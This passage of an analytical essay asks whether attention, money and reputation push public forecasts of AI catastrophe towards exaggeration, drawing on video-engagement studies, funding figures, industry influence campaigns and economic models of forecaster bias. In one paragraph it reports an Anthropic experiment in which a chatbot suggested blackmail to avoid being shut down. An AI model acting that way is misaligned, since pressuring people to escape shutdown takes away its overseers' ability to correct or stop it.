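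Neither team separated fear from other bad news, but a study of food videos did. Shin and Chaudhary (2026), in *Fear Doesn't Go Viral, It Lingers*, used a language model to identify which of 97,234 TikTok videos about food used alarmist language to create unnecessary fear, for example by calling ordinary ingredients poison. These videos got 62 per cent fewer views than the others. Viewers shared them 1.7 to 2.1 times as often per view, after adjustments for differences such as video length and year, and kept discussing them about 1.6 times as long. Together, the view and share figures imply that a fear video gets roughly 65 to 80 per cent as many shares as another video. The researchers had no data on creators' follower counts, so some of the gap in views may exist because smaller accounts make more of these videos.

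If alarming AI forecasts follow the same pattern as food scares, most will reach fewer people than cheerful videos about AI, but the people they reach will discuss them for longer and share them more readily. This would help an advocate who wants committed supporters more than a creator who depends on advertising income.

### How much alarm about AI people see

Measurements of AI content are scarcer and less rigorous. Free Systems' *Memes > Doom* covers about 25,000 TikTok and YouTube videos about AI from 2026, with over two billion views in total. Videos that embraced AI outnumbered those that rejected it by about three to one. Weighted by views, existential risk made up 8 per cent of the hostile videos, against 22 per cent for the theft of artists' work and 19 per cent for deepfakes and misinformation. If the three-to-one ratio also holds for views, existential risk accounts for roughly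 2 per cent of what people watched. The sample comes from keyword searches and leaves out X, where Coxon's posts spread, so it misses the biggest success an extinction warning has had.

*Exploring Societal Concerns and Perceptions of AI* (2025), another analysis of YouTube videos, found a broadly similar pattern. Videos about entertainment and practical uses of AI tended to get more views, likes and comments, while speculation about the future mostly attracted people who already knew the subject. But discussions of ethical and existential risks also drew a lot of engagement, which fits the finding about food.

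The British non-profit ControlAI has found that an alarming message reaches few people without an existing audience. *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that all the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 had just over 8,000 views in total. One video that it paid an established creator to make got 1.6 million views, and an episode of the science show SciShow that it sponsored got 1.8 million. The viewers were the creators' existing audiences, who came for other reasons. Hank Green, the SciShow star who made the sponsored episode, says he leans towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us".

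Within a single channel, though, a more extreme claim can greatly increase views. Drew Spartz runs Species, a YouTube channel about AI safety with more than 300,000 subscribers. He made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested that it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down, and it flopped. Then he found a detail in the research paper that let him replace "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, and the video got 10 million views. Robertson and colleagues' method would probably miss this effect, since both words are negative and the count would stay the same. This is one creator's account of one video, and nobody knows how it would have done with the old title and more time. But creators learn from their own viewing figures, whether or not a controlled trial would confirm what they learn.

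Some long, serious videos also find very large audiences. In 2025 the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours released a documentary about *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI development runs out of control. ChanaMessinger (2025) reports in *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* that it got 8.9 million views and about 1.4 million hours of watching, or more than nine minutes per view. A second documentary, about the time xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", got 2.7 million views. Watch time per view was almost exactly the same for both, so the *AI 2027* documentary got more views but didn't hold people's attention for longer. 80,000 Hours later put the view totals above 10 million and 3 million.

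These successes are exceptions, and the rewards for alarm seem very unequal. Most alarming videos about AI reach few people, while a handful reach millions. Creators can't know in advance which videos will succeed, but they can see that the most successful ones featured murder or the end of human control.

### Andrew Ng's account of escalation

Andrew Ng argues that attention can change what commentators say. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter in his company's newsletter, The Batch, he asks why people who know a lot about AI take positions he considers closer to science fiction than to science. He says he has seen people start with mild statements about AI's dangers, get some attention or praise for them, and become more alarmist over time. He thinks commitment and consistency bias, the tendency to feel bound by what one has already said, then keeps them going. Someone who has told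 a large audience that AI will probably kill everyone would find it embarrassing to say later that it probably won't.

Ng's account is plausible, and both mechanisms are familiar from everyday life, but he names nobody and gives no figures. He concedes that an individual's motives are hard to guess, so he prefers to argue about policies on their merits. He also says that he strongly favours open-source AI, which some safety laws would restrict.

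To test Ng's account, researchers would need a dated record of what many commentators said over several years, and of how much attention each statement drew compared with that person's usual level. If Ng is right, commentators whose alarming statements drew unusually high attention should go on to make stronger ones than commentators whose statements drew no more than normal. Researchers would have to compare people over the same months, because AI has advanced quickly and some people may have become more worried for good reasons. The test would be stronger if the extra attention came by luck, for instance because someone happened to post on a day with little other news. Researchers should also test sceptics, who get praise from their own followers. If praise makes sceptics more dismissive too, Ng's account would apply to public argument in general and would not explain why forecasts would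 err towards doom in particular.

Public debate can also become more alarming without anybody changing their mind. If ten commentators hold fixed views and only the two most alarmed get much attention, those two will be the best known after a few years. This is how the Rolodex hypothesis works, since it holds that an extreme view brings media attention whether or not it proves right. Ng's mechanism instead requires individuals to change, so distinguishing the two would require a record of the same people over time.

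Jeffrey Ladish's case shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether a commentator is using alarming language to win attention or because he believes it. He left Anthropic in 2022 and founded Palisade Research, the non-profit behind the interviews with laboratory staff. He told an audience of content creators in Berkeley that technical terms meant nothing to people outside the field, and that he got through to strangers in bars and airports once he started saying "I think we might all die." To someone who had only his public statements, his language would seem to grow more frightening as the response improved, as Ng describes. Ladish says he already believed it and had finally found a way to say it. Spartz has also moved from covering industry news to telling stories about AI takeovers, because he thinks stories reach a more primitive emotion. Neither case shows that the man's estimate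 of the danger went up.

Ng's second mechanism implies that people who have committed themselves in public should rarely lower their estimates. The worried forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week exercise did lower theirs a little, but they were paid to discuss the question with opponents and had no followers to disappoint.

### What video channels cost and earn

Followers become income through advertising, sponsorship or donations. In 2025 Chen and Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to work out what donors get for their money when they support videos about AI safety. Austin Chen works at Manifund, a charitable funding platform that counts such videos among its most popular projects, and Marcus Abramovitch helps to distribute its grants. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

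quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment

The first three terms give the time people spent watching. Where creators didn't supply figures, Chen and Abramovitch assumed that viewers watched 33 per cent of a video. The other three terms, audience, fidelity and alignment, are judgements. Audience is higher when the viewers are influential or at a turning point in their careers. Fidelity measures how well a video conveys an important message, compared with the videos of Robert Miles, a well-known early maker of videos on AI safety. Alignment runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the message matches what the donor wants people to hear. Chen and Abramovitch then divided the result by the cost, including a market salary for the creators' time, minus any income the channel earned.

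Good channels scored 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. Paying to promote an existing video on YouTube buys about 8 minutes of viewing per dollar, and paying people the average global wage to watch would buy about 10. This comparison favors the channels, because much of their score comes from the adjustments. Chen and Abramovitch put Miles's total costs at about a million dollars and his viewing time at 31.6 million minutes, or about 32 minutes per dollar before any adjustment. That is a good result, four times what promotion buys, but much less dramatic than the adjusted scores.

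Two channels that earn their own revenue, Spartz's and Cognitive Revolution, scored best, partly because of the accounting. Cognitive Revolution had cost about 750,000 dollars over two years and brought in 500,000, so Chen and Abramovitch divided its viewing time by the remaining 250,000, which tripled its score. That is reasonable for a donor deciding where a gift will go furthest, but it doesn't show that alarm is profitable. Cognitive Revolution is an interview podcast about AI in general, and Chen and Abramovitch say that most of the channels they looked at make no profit and rely on donations. Spartz told them he had spent 100,000 dollars on all his videos, plus about a year of his own time, which they valued at another 100,000.

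One creator, who makes short clips for TikTok as well as longer videos, objected strongly in the comments. He said that the estimate of his viewing time was about ten times too low and that his grant had cost 8,000 dollars, not 24,000. With his numbers, his score rose from 18 to 389, above the range for good channels. He pointed out that the 17 million views credited to the Future of Life Institute's podcast belonged to its whole YouTube channel, and that the podcast itself had about a million. Viewers of his own most popular podcasts watched about 12 per cent of them, not the assumed 33. He added that some podcasts buy advertising to raise their view counts, so a donor who pays for those views is paying for adverts. Before publication, he had told Abramovitch that the draft missed important data and had offered to help. An estimate that changes twentyfold when one creator supplies his own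 numbers can't support a ranking, but it still gives a rough idea of what these videos cost.

Donors who want political pressure may also care more about how many viewers act than about minutes watched. A small channel called Siliconversations made a video for ControlAI's campaign, titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You", which urged viewers to email their elected representatives. The video led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views.

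The formula also has no term for a video's accuracy. Fidelity covers how well a message gets across, and alignment covers whether the donor agrees with it. A donor could mark down a misleading video under either heading, but the method doesn't require it. Donors who chose channels this way would reward persuasive videos that support what they already believe. This incentive is easier to document than Ng's because the funders put their method in writing.

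### Grants, books and salaries

Alarm seems to bring in donations, at least on subjects other than AI. In experiments, Sinclair Lab rewrote environmental headlines to stress either crisis or opportunity. Both versions made people more eager to read and share the stories than the originals did. The crisis version increased sharing and real donations to charity the most, but people remembered the details of those stories less well.

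Most of the money behind AI safety has come from a few rich people who have followed the subject for years, not from people moved by a headline. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade on non-profits and grants to make elite institutions take the danger seriously. Two of the most influential, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, were also early investors in Anthropic. More recently, groups have started paying for popular content. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month on them. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60 per cent of their work in that time dealt with AI's effects on society, which could mean job losses as easily as extinction.

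Books probably matter less as a source of income. If a hardback sells for 30 dollars and its authors earn 15 per cent, a common rate for successful titles, 100,000 copies would earn them 450,000 dollars before the agent's fee and any split between co-authors. Few non-fiction books sell that many. A book does more for a commentator by bringing invitations and free publicity. For example, 80,000 Hours followed its first two documentaries with one about the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

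Salaries are the clearest case of regular income from worst-case forecasting. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute pays Yudkowsky about $600,000 a year and Soares about $235,000, according to figures cited in an online argument about the Mechanize essay. One participant said that if the two men announced that the risk was very low, donations would probably stop and both would lose their jobs. Others replied that these salaries are ordinary in the AI industry. METR pays senior researchers up to $450,000, and researchers who study dangerous capabilities at OpenAI start at $310,000 to $460,000 plus shares. Soares used to be a software engineer at Google and Microsoft and could presumably return to that work.

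Yudkowsky answered that a donor had once given him cryptocurrency, separately from his salary, partly so that he could afford to change his mind. He also said that he had already changed the institute's direction twice. In 2001 he decided that making AI safe was a problem in its own right, and in the early 2020s he gave up on technical research succeeding in time and turned to warning the public. The first change risked upsetting the institute's main funder, who had been paying for it to build AI as fast as possible. But both changes were towards greater worry, so they don't show whether his donors would keep supporting him if he became less worried.

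The financial incentive to hold a view depends on how much less someone would earn after changing their mind. A talented engineer might lose little or even gain by switching, because AI companies pay more. An advocate whose only experience is in warning about AI would lose more, and there are probably many more such people now that the field has its own fellowships and grants. A co-founder of Mechanize, who disagrees with Yudkowsky about almost everything, called the idea that money had shaped Yudkowsky's views very weak, and admitted that he stood to profit far more from his own views. He thought that people's social circles influence them more than money does.

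Donors can affect public debate without changing anyone's mind, by funding people who already share their concern to work on it full time. Someone who concludes that the risk is small usually moves on to other work. The people still speaking about the risk would then be more worried than the average informed person, even if all of them were sincere.

### Who pays for the opposite message

Companies and investors with a stake in AI now also pay commentators, often to mock or oppose the forecasts. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts the amount that AI developers, executives and investors gave to political groups before the midterm elections at over $180 million. These groups include super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, and non-profits that don't disclose their donors. The money went to both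 sides of the argument, with Anthropic funding supporters of stricter rules. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, the pro-regulation group Public First, which Anthropic backs in part, spent more than $63 million. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and is backed by the investor Marc Andreessen, spent at least $54 million.

Some of the industry money pays for what looks like popular opinion. Leading the Future funds a non-profit, Build American AI, which claims more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement* estimates that Build American AI spent $500,000 to $600,000 on adverts to collect the sign-ups, or about a dollar each. In the adverts, the group asked people to help America "beat China".

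Build American AI also hired influencers. *WIRED* broke the story, and IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* describes two stages. Lifestyle creators first praised American AI in posts about family routines and productivity, some of which carried an advertising label that didn't say who had paid. Marketing agencies then looked for creators to talk about the danger from China. The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ* reports a price of 5,000 dollars for a single TikTok video. By comparison, the clip-maker who objected to Manifund's figures was getting 2,000 dollars a week. In one suggested script, the speaker worries that China could get their children's personal data and take American jobs. OpenAI said it had no corporate connection with either group and had given them no money, although its president, Greg Brockman,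 has personally donated to Leading the Future.

Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* uses tracking links in posts on X to identify more than 80 influencers who were probably paid, through the marketing company Urban Legend, to promote articles about AI. The articles mostly favoured the AI industry, and some attacked "AI doomers". Of at least two dozen AI campaigns, only three promoted articles that urged caution about AI. Most of the posts weren't labelled as adverts. An old version of the company's contract bases creators' pay on results, such as clicks or sign-ups. There is good evidence that Urban Legend ran the campaigns, but it is less clear who ordered most of them. The company declined to comment.

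*A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, by Lorenz and Johnston, links sockpuppet accounts to Leading the Future partly by their timing. An X account called "Doomers are dumb" appeared ten days after Build American AI filed its founding papers. It posted generic jokes until October, when it began posting constantly about AI and arguing with "Jonathan Doomer", a supposed AI sceptic whose account began posting about AI the same day. Johnston runs the Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns against AI companies and publishes Model Republic, so the two investigations are not independent.

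A creator with no firm opinion about AI could therefore find paid work on either side, and could earn more from a single pro-industry video than from two weeks of making clips about AI safety. The industry's campaigns also use alarm. Their script about China frightens viewers with a threat to the speaker's children, but contains no more evidence for it than a bad video about extinction does.

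## How competition for reputation rewards extreme forecasts

Even without a sponsor, commentators who want their forecasts noticed, or ranked above their rivals', can gain by claiming more than they believe. This is true even when they all agree about the danger. Economists worked out why by studying forecasts of economic growth, and computer scientists have since extended the argument to forecasting contests. The incentives they found don't always favour predictions of disaster.

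### Why forecasters who agree make different predictions

The average of professional economists' forecasts, called the consensus forecast, is more accurate over time than almost any individual economist's. A forecaster who cared only about accuracy could copy this publicly available average, yet many depart from it year after year. In *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Laster, Bennett and Geoum attribute this to what employers pay for. A company loses money when the forecasts it plans with are wrong, but it also attracts clients when the business press names its economist the year's best forecaster. The press has little reason to mention who did worst.

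In their model, everyone knows the probability f(x) of each possible outcome x, and everyone can see how many forecasters, n(x), are predicting it. Someone who predicts x can expect to earn

w* − s(μ − x)² + bP·f(x)/n(x)

The first term, w*, is basic pay. The second is the penalty for inaccuracy, which grows with the square of the distance between the forecast and μ, the average outcome that everyone expects. The size of this penalty also depends on s, which measures how much the employer cares about accuracy. The third term is the reward for publicity. P is what the publicity is worth to the firm, and b sets how much of it reaches the forecaster. The forecaster has a chance f(x) of being right, and splits the credit with everyone else who made the same prediction.

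If employers care only about accuracy, b is zero and everyone forecasts μ. If they care only about publicity, s is zero and forecasters look for the outcome with the highest f(x)/n(x), which means a fairly likely outcome that few rivals have claimed. Whenever one outcome has a better ratio than another, people switch to it until the crowding removes the advantage. They stop when the ratio is the same everywhere, and that happens when

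n(x) = N·f(x)

where N is the total number of forecasters. An outcome with a 10 per cent probability then attracts 10 per cent of the forecasters, although they all agree that something else is likelier. When employers value both accuracy and publicity, the forecasts bunch around μ, and they bunch more tightly the larger s is relative to b. If employers differ, the forecasters with the most to gain from publicity make the most extreme predictions.

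### A hundred commentators and a 5 per cent risk

The same arithmetic applies to a catastrophe. Suppose 100 commentators all put the chance of an AI catastrophe by some date at 5 per cent, and each must predict either catastrophe or safety. Counting catastrophe as 1 and safety as 0 makes μ equal to 0.05. If only publicity matters, five of them predict catastrophe and 95 predict safety. Each of the five has a 5 per cent chance of winning a fifth of the prize, and each of the 95 has a 95 per cent chance of winning a ninety-fifth of it. Both have an expected share of 1 per cent, so nobody has a reason to switch.

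Accuracy makes the alarming prediction more expensive. Its expected penalty is s × 0.95², or about 0.9s, while the penalty for predicting safety is almost nothing. If bP is 100 and n people predict catastrophe, the two predictions pay equally when

5/n − 95/(100 − n) = 0.9s

About 2.7 people predict catastrophe when s = 1, and about 0.9 when s = 5. The model allows fractions of a person. If it allowed only whole numbers, two people would predict catastrophe when s = 1 and nobody would when s = 5.

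An audience that heard five experts predict a catastrophe and 95 rule it out would think they were bitterly divided, even though all 100 believe the same thing. When only publicity is rewarded, 5 per cent of commentators predict an event with a 5 per cent probability, so the group as a whole doesn't exaggerate the danger. When accuracy is rewarded too, the share falls to 2.7 or 0.9 per cent, and the group understates the danger. Laster and colleagues show that the consensus forecast is unbiased when outcomes are spread evenly around the average, as they roughly are for economic growth. For a rare catastrophe the outcomes are lopsided, and competition makes the consensus too optimistic.

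Competition to be right can explain why a few commentators sound far more certain than they are, but it can't explain why a whole profession would lean towards catastrophe, unless the audience hears much more from those few than from everyone else. This is a problem for critics who blame competition for an excess of doom.

### The test on growth forecasts

Laster and colleagues tested the model on 1,197 forecasts of American economic growth for the year ahead, which 129 organisations gave to the newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* between 1976 and 1995. They predicted that economists at industrial companies would stay close to the consensus, because those companies use forecasts mainly for their own planning. They expected independent forecasters, mostly consultants and advisory firms, to stray furthest, because they have to promote themselves and so care most about publicity. They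 expected banks, brokers and firms that build economic models to fall in between.

Independent forecasters strayed from the consensus by 0.82 percentage points on average, compared with 0.37 for industrial companies. The type of employer explained 10 per cent of the variation in how far forecasters strayed. Straying also reduced accuracy, since the independents made the largest errors. Of 38 organisations with long records, only one beat the consensus over the whole period. Four beat it in the first half and ten in the second, but none beat it in both.

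The evidence is indirect, as Laster and colleagues acknowledge. People who enjoy disagreeing may prefer to work for themselves, in which case self-employment doesn't cause their bold forecasts. Other economists think that forecasters who stray from the consensus are overconfident. The data also fit these explanations, because they show who made bold forecasts but not what those forecasters privately believed.

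The independents also strayed in both directions, and on average their forecasts were no more optimistic or pessimistic than anyone else's. If AI commentators behave the same way, those whose living depends on their public profile should include both the most dismissive and the most alarmed people in the debate.

### Contests that only the winner wins

AI commentators usually give probabilities instead of a single prediction. Proper scoring rules are a standard way to get people to report probabilities honestly, because forecasters expect their best score when they state the probability they believe. The most common rule gives a score of 1 − (y − x)², where y is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes an event is 80 per cent likely has an expected score of 0.84 if they say 80 per cent, and about 0.82 if they say 95 per cent.

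Forecasters lose the incentive to be honest if only the highest score wins a prize. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two forecasters who believe an event is 80 and 90 per cent likely. If both are honest, the first wins only when the event fails to happen, which she thinks has a 20 per cent chance. If she claims anything above 90, she wins whenever it happens. By her estimate, this raises her chance of winning to 80 per cent and lowers her expected score by only about two hundredths of a point.

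Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, found that forecasters who care about beating a rival as well as about their score typically exaggerate their probabilities towards zero or one. Forecasters with excellent judgement can therefore look overconfident, though a listener who knows about the incentive can correct for the exaggeration.

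Competition for reputation usually leads commentators to understate the risk of catastrophes that most people think unlikely. If a commentator believes the risk is 5 per cent and her rival says 2, she wins by reporting her true estimate only if the catastrophe happens. If she says 1 per cent instead, she wins if it doesn't happen, which she thinks is 95 per cent likely. A two-person contest would push up only the estimates of people who think catastrophe is more likely than not, and few commentators do.

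When there are many rivals, a few forecasters do better by going against the majority. In *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games*, Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues (2026) analysed contests in which all forecasters share the same belief and can report any probability. For an event with a 5 per cent probability, once there are more than 20 forecasters, every stable set of fixed choices has all of them reporting exactly 0 or 1. In a group of 100, five would report 1 and 95 would report 0. The growth model with publicity alone produces the same split, but its forecasters have to choose between yes and no.

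If all the forecasters randomise in the same way, none of them backs an event whose probability is below one divided by the number of forecasters. A hundred such forecasters who all accepted the superforecasters' median estimate of 0.38 per cent for extinction by AI would all report zero.

Frongillo and colleagues conclude that the winner's forecast provides very little information about the odds, because the winner is someone whose guess happened to be right. The forecasts of the whole group together can reveal the odds. The researchers also point out that a well-informed contestant may choose an extreme forecast after calculating that it gives the best chance of winning, so such a forecast isn't necessarily a sign of carelessness or ignorance.

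Real contestants make such calculations. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball results on Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions. He built a model of the games and a model of what his rivals were likely to submit, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

Forecasting platforms have also rewarded bold forecasts. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) found that tournaments on Metaculus, a popular forecasting site, encouraged people to distort their probabilities because only the top few places earned money. Competitors also had a reason to keep useful information to themselves. The site's ordinary leaderboard at the time rewarded conformity instead, because people could climb it by making many predictions. One of the two researchers, himself a top-50 forecaster there, thought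 a newcomer could reach the top 100 within months by just copying the crowd's median.

The incentive to make extreme forecasts also depends on a forecaster's standing. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) found in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that, in contests with many events, a forecaster who is far ahead does better by moving towards everyone else. For example, one contestant might know that each event has a 90 per cent chance, while the others know nothing and say 50. Over several dozen events she wins more often by reporting 70 than by reporting anything close to 90, because the moderate number protects her lead against bad luck. A contestant who is behind does better by moving away from everyone else. If commentators compete in this way, an unknown one gains more from an extreme forecast than a famous one does.

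### A contest that rewards honesty

Witkowski and colleagues proved that a forecasting contest cannot give everyone a strict reason to be honest unless it chooses the winner partly at random. Without randomness, a contest has only a finite number of possible results, while a forecaster can report any number between 0 and 1, so some dishonest reports must do exactly as well as the honest one. They solve this by awarding the prize by lottery and giving more accurate forecasters better odds.

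In a contest on a single event, each of the n forecasters starts with a 1/n chance of winning. To each person's chance, the organiser adds 1/n times the difference between that person's score under a proper scoring rule and the average score of the others. The resulting chances are never negative and always add up to one. Forecasters can't affect each other's scores, so they can improve their chances only by raising their own expected scores, and the scoring rule makes honesty the best way to do that.

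The forecaster who believed in 80 per cent could previously quadruple her chance of winning by exaggerating, but under the lottery exaggerating slightly lowers it. If she honestly says 80 and her rival honestly says 90, she has a 50.5 per cent chance of winning by her own estimate. If she says 95 instead, her chance drops to 49.4 per cent.

In a single lottery, the better forecaster often loses because both forecasters' chances of winning are close to 50%. For contests on many independent events, Witkowski and colleagues therefore run one lottery per event and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the best forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches 100%.

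Public debate is much closer to a contest with a single prize than to this lottery, because newspapers and conference organisers give airtime to whoever stands out. The lottery also works only for events that everyone can check afterwards. It would suit forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do next year, but it can't score a forecast of extinction.

### What a correct extreme forecast shows

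People whose bold predictions come true gain a reputation for insight, and audiences then ask them about other things. Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement, which they measure by accuracy over a wide range of forecasts. They derived this from a formal model and found the same pattern in two laboratory experiments and in the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economic forecasters.

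Extreme outcomes are rare, so forecasters who weigh all the available information seldom predict them. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that the people who do are more often those who overreact to a signal or trust their gut. An invented example shows how this can mislead an audience. In a group of forecasters, the careful half predict an extreme event in 1 per cent of quarters, and half of those predictions are right. The other half overreact and predict an extreme event in 20 per cent of quarters, and a tenth of those predictions are right. The careful forecasters therefore make a correct extreme prediction in 0.5 per cent of quarters and the others in 2 per cent, so four out of five correct extreme predictions come from the worse forecasters.

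Denrell (2013) said in the Harvard Business Review interview *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* that the analyst who correctly predicted the largest number of unusual events, six, had the worst record of all. His forecasts missed by 41.5 per cent on average, compared with 17.4 per cent for the others. Another economist, Sung Won Sohn, correctly predicted high inflation after visiting a Californian maker of 250-dollar jeans that couldn't keep up with demand. In the two previous periods he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

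Poor judgement may not be the whole explanation, because some of the extreme forecasters may have known they were taking a long shot. Denrell chose these forecasts because he thought the economists had no incentive to be optimistic. But Laster and colleagues note that the *Journal* gives its most accurate forecaster a separate article, which is an incentive to be bold in either direction. Audiences should discount an extreme forecaster's next prediction whether the last one came from poor judgement or a deliberate long shot.

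People who expected rapid AI progress when most experts didn't have had a public success. Denrell and Fang's result is a reason not to trust their extinction estimates just because of that success. The result applies less well to someone who predicted fast progress year after year. Inflation fluctuates, so a forecaster who overreacts will often be wrong. But AI has kept advancing, and someone who was right about it many times probably wasn't just reacting to noise. A useful check is to count all of that person's predictions, including the forgotten ones.

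### The pull towards the consensus

Concern for reputation can also make people act alike. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers who worry about how the labour market sees them may copy other managers' investments and ignore their own good information. Valsecchi (2018), in *Learning from Experts*, a survey of research on why experts slant their advice, calls this mechanism "sharing-the-blame".

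Two experts give their views one after the other. Able experts all receive the same signal, which is informative but sometimes wrong, and poor experts receive noise. Neither expert knows which kind they are. If the second contradicts the first, an observer concludes that at least one of them is a poor expert. If the two agree and turn out to be wrong, the observer can still believe that both are able and received the same wrong signal. So the second expert repeats the first one's view, even when their own signal contradicts it.

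Fear of looking foolish by being wrong alone could hold down forecasts of catastrophe where most colleagues are relaxed and hold them up where most are alarmed. The AI-safety leaders polled in February 2026, for example, gave a much higher median forecast than researchers who publish at the main AI conferences. A researcher who joined the AI-safety community and copied their new colleagues would raise their estimate without learning anything. The polls can't show how much copying happens, because members of each group also share arguments and experiences that could lead them to similar estimates without it.

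Herding makes experts' views less independent, so a commentator who disagrees with close colleagues deserves somewhat more attention, unless the commentator profits from standing out.

Theories disagree about whether a strong reputation makes people more or less likely to follow others. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, a study of stock analysts, argues that people with a high reputation are less likely to herd, because they trust their own information more and their standing protects them if they turn out to be wrong. In Monroe and colleagues' contests, however, the clear leader moves towards the others. The theory about analysts fits a Nobel laureate such as Hinton better, because he won't lose the prize over a bad forecast, whereas a contest leader can lose first place to a single rival.

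Career stage may matter too. In a model by the economists Canice Prendergast and Lars Stole, which Valsecchi describes, an expert tries to look talented by responding to each new piece of information. Early on, the expert overreacts, because talented people have more information to react to. Later, the expert reacts too little, because a large change of mind would suggest that the earlier views were wrong. Ng attributed commentators' stubbornness to a psychological need for consistency, but in this model experts become stubborn to protect their reputations. In either case, a forecaster's p(doom) could stay the same even if the evidence had changed.

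Whether forecasters gain reputation by agreeing with others or by standing out depends largely on who is judging them. An academic committee or an employer compares people with their peers and punishes mistakes the peers did not make, which encourages conformity. A podcast audience remembers the person who said something different. A researcher could therefore have reason to stay close to colleagues' estimates while working at a laboratory, and to depart from them after leaving to write a book.

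### The Rolodex hypothesis

The growth model rewards forecasters only if they turn out to be right, so it is a poor fit for forecasts of extinction. Nobody would survive to benefit from the publicity. Setting the publicity term to zero for extinction leaves no reward for predicting it, only the penalty for inaccuracy, so all 100 commentators in the worked example would predict survival. The model can still explain bold forecasts of lesser disasters, because someone who predicted a cyberattack that blacked out a country could become famous afterwards.

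Laster and colleagues mention another possibility, the Rolodex hypothesis, named after the rotating card index in which journalists kept their contacts. It holds that forecasters gain publicity from an extreme view whether or not it proves correct. Decision-makers want to hear how good or bad things could get, and a reporter who needs a pessimist calls a well-known one. Forecasters get this publicity before the outcome is known, so a forecast of extinction can earn it as easily as a forecast of a recession.

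Unlike the growth model, this version can produce an excess of catastrophe forecasts. Suppose editors, wanting balance, give half of their attention to people who predict catastrophe and half to people who don't, and each side divides its half among its members. The 100 commentators, who all believe the risk is 5 per cent, would then split evenly between the two forecasts. With the same value of publicity as before and an accuracy weight of s = 1, about 31 would still predict catastrophe, compared with 2.7 when only correct forecasts are rewarded.

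If accuracy carries no weight, the share of commentators who predict catastrophe equals the share of attention that such predictions receive. Competition therefore produces too many of these predictions only if their share of attention is larger than the probability of catastrophe. In the TikTok and YouTube sample, existential risk made up roughly 2 per cent of what people watched, so competition would produce too few. In the weeks after Coxon's resignation, when extinction dominated coverage of AI, it could have produced far too many. Attention that varies this much is also an unreliable basis for a career for anyone who isn't already known for predicting catastrophe.

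Laster and colleagues didn't test the hypothesis, but they note that, unlike their own model, it implies that forecasters who regularly stray from the consensus should always stray in the same direction, as perennial bulls or bears. Yudkowsky and Pinker, at opposite ends of the AI debate, have each kept to their side for years. But people who sincerely hold a view are also consistent, so this doesn't show which explanation is right. The hypothesis fits some commentators much better than others. Yudkowsky's near-certainty of catastrophe would make him stand out in any journalist's list of contacts. Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent is close to what ordinary researchers say in surveys, though they were answering a somewhat broader question, and his Nobel prize would bring journalists to him whatever number he gave.

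These studies examined economists, stock analysts, contest entrants and laboratory volunteers, not people who talk about AI. The most direct test would compare the forecasts that AI commentators make in public with those the same people give confidentially. If competition for attention inflates their public forecasts, the confidential ones should be lower.

The little evidence on private views gives that idea limited support. The researchers who answer AI Impacts' surveys gain no personal publicity from their answers, yet about half of them put extinction or disempowerment at 10 per cent or more. Coxon says that executives fear more in private than they admit in public, the opposite of what the Rolodex hypothesis predicts. But executives, unlike independent authors, have shareholders and regulators listening, so researchers would have to compare public and private views separately for each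 group.

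## What happens when a forecast fails or cannot be tested

An extreme forecast can bring a commentator attention long before anyone knows whether it was right. Commentators would have less reason to exaggerate if they reliably lost standing when they were wrong. This penalty is weak for forecasts of extinction, because people can almost never agree that one has failed.

### Why extinction forecasts escape scoring

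People can use a proper scoring rule to grade a probability only once they know the outcome. If a forecast of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to grade it, so people can only ever observe that it hasn't come true yet.

Many of the forecasts have no date. Yudkowsky has mostly refused to name a year. Others have distant dates. In May 2023 Hinton predicted, with little confidence in the range, that AI would overtake human intelligence in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call him wrong before 2043. Some forecasts carry conditions. Williams's reported 70 per cent within three years assumed no regulation and no coordinated slowdown, so it would no longer apply if one serious law passed. And if people take precautions and no catastrophe follows, the forecaster can credit the precautions while the sceptic says there was never any danger.

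Even when a forecast has a date, a quiet year says little about a modest probability. Suppose a forecaster puts 10 per cent on extinction within ten years and spreads it evenly, one percentage point for each year. After one uneventful year she should drop that year's point and rescale what remains:

9 / 99 = 9.1 per cent for the remaining nine years

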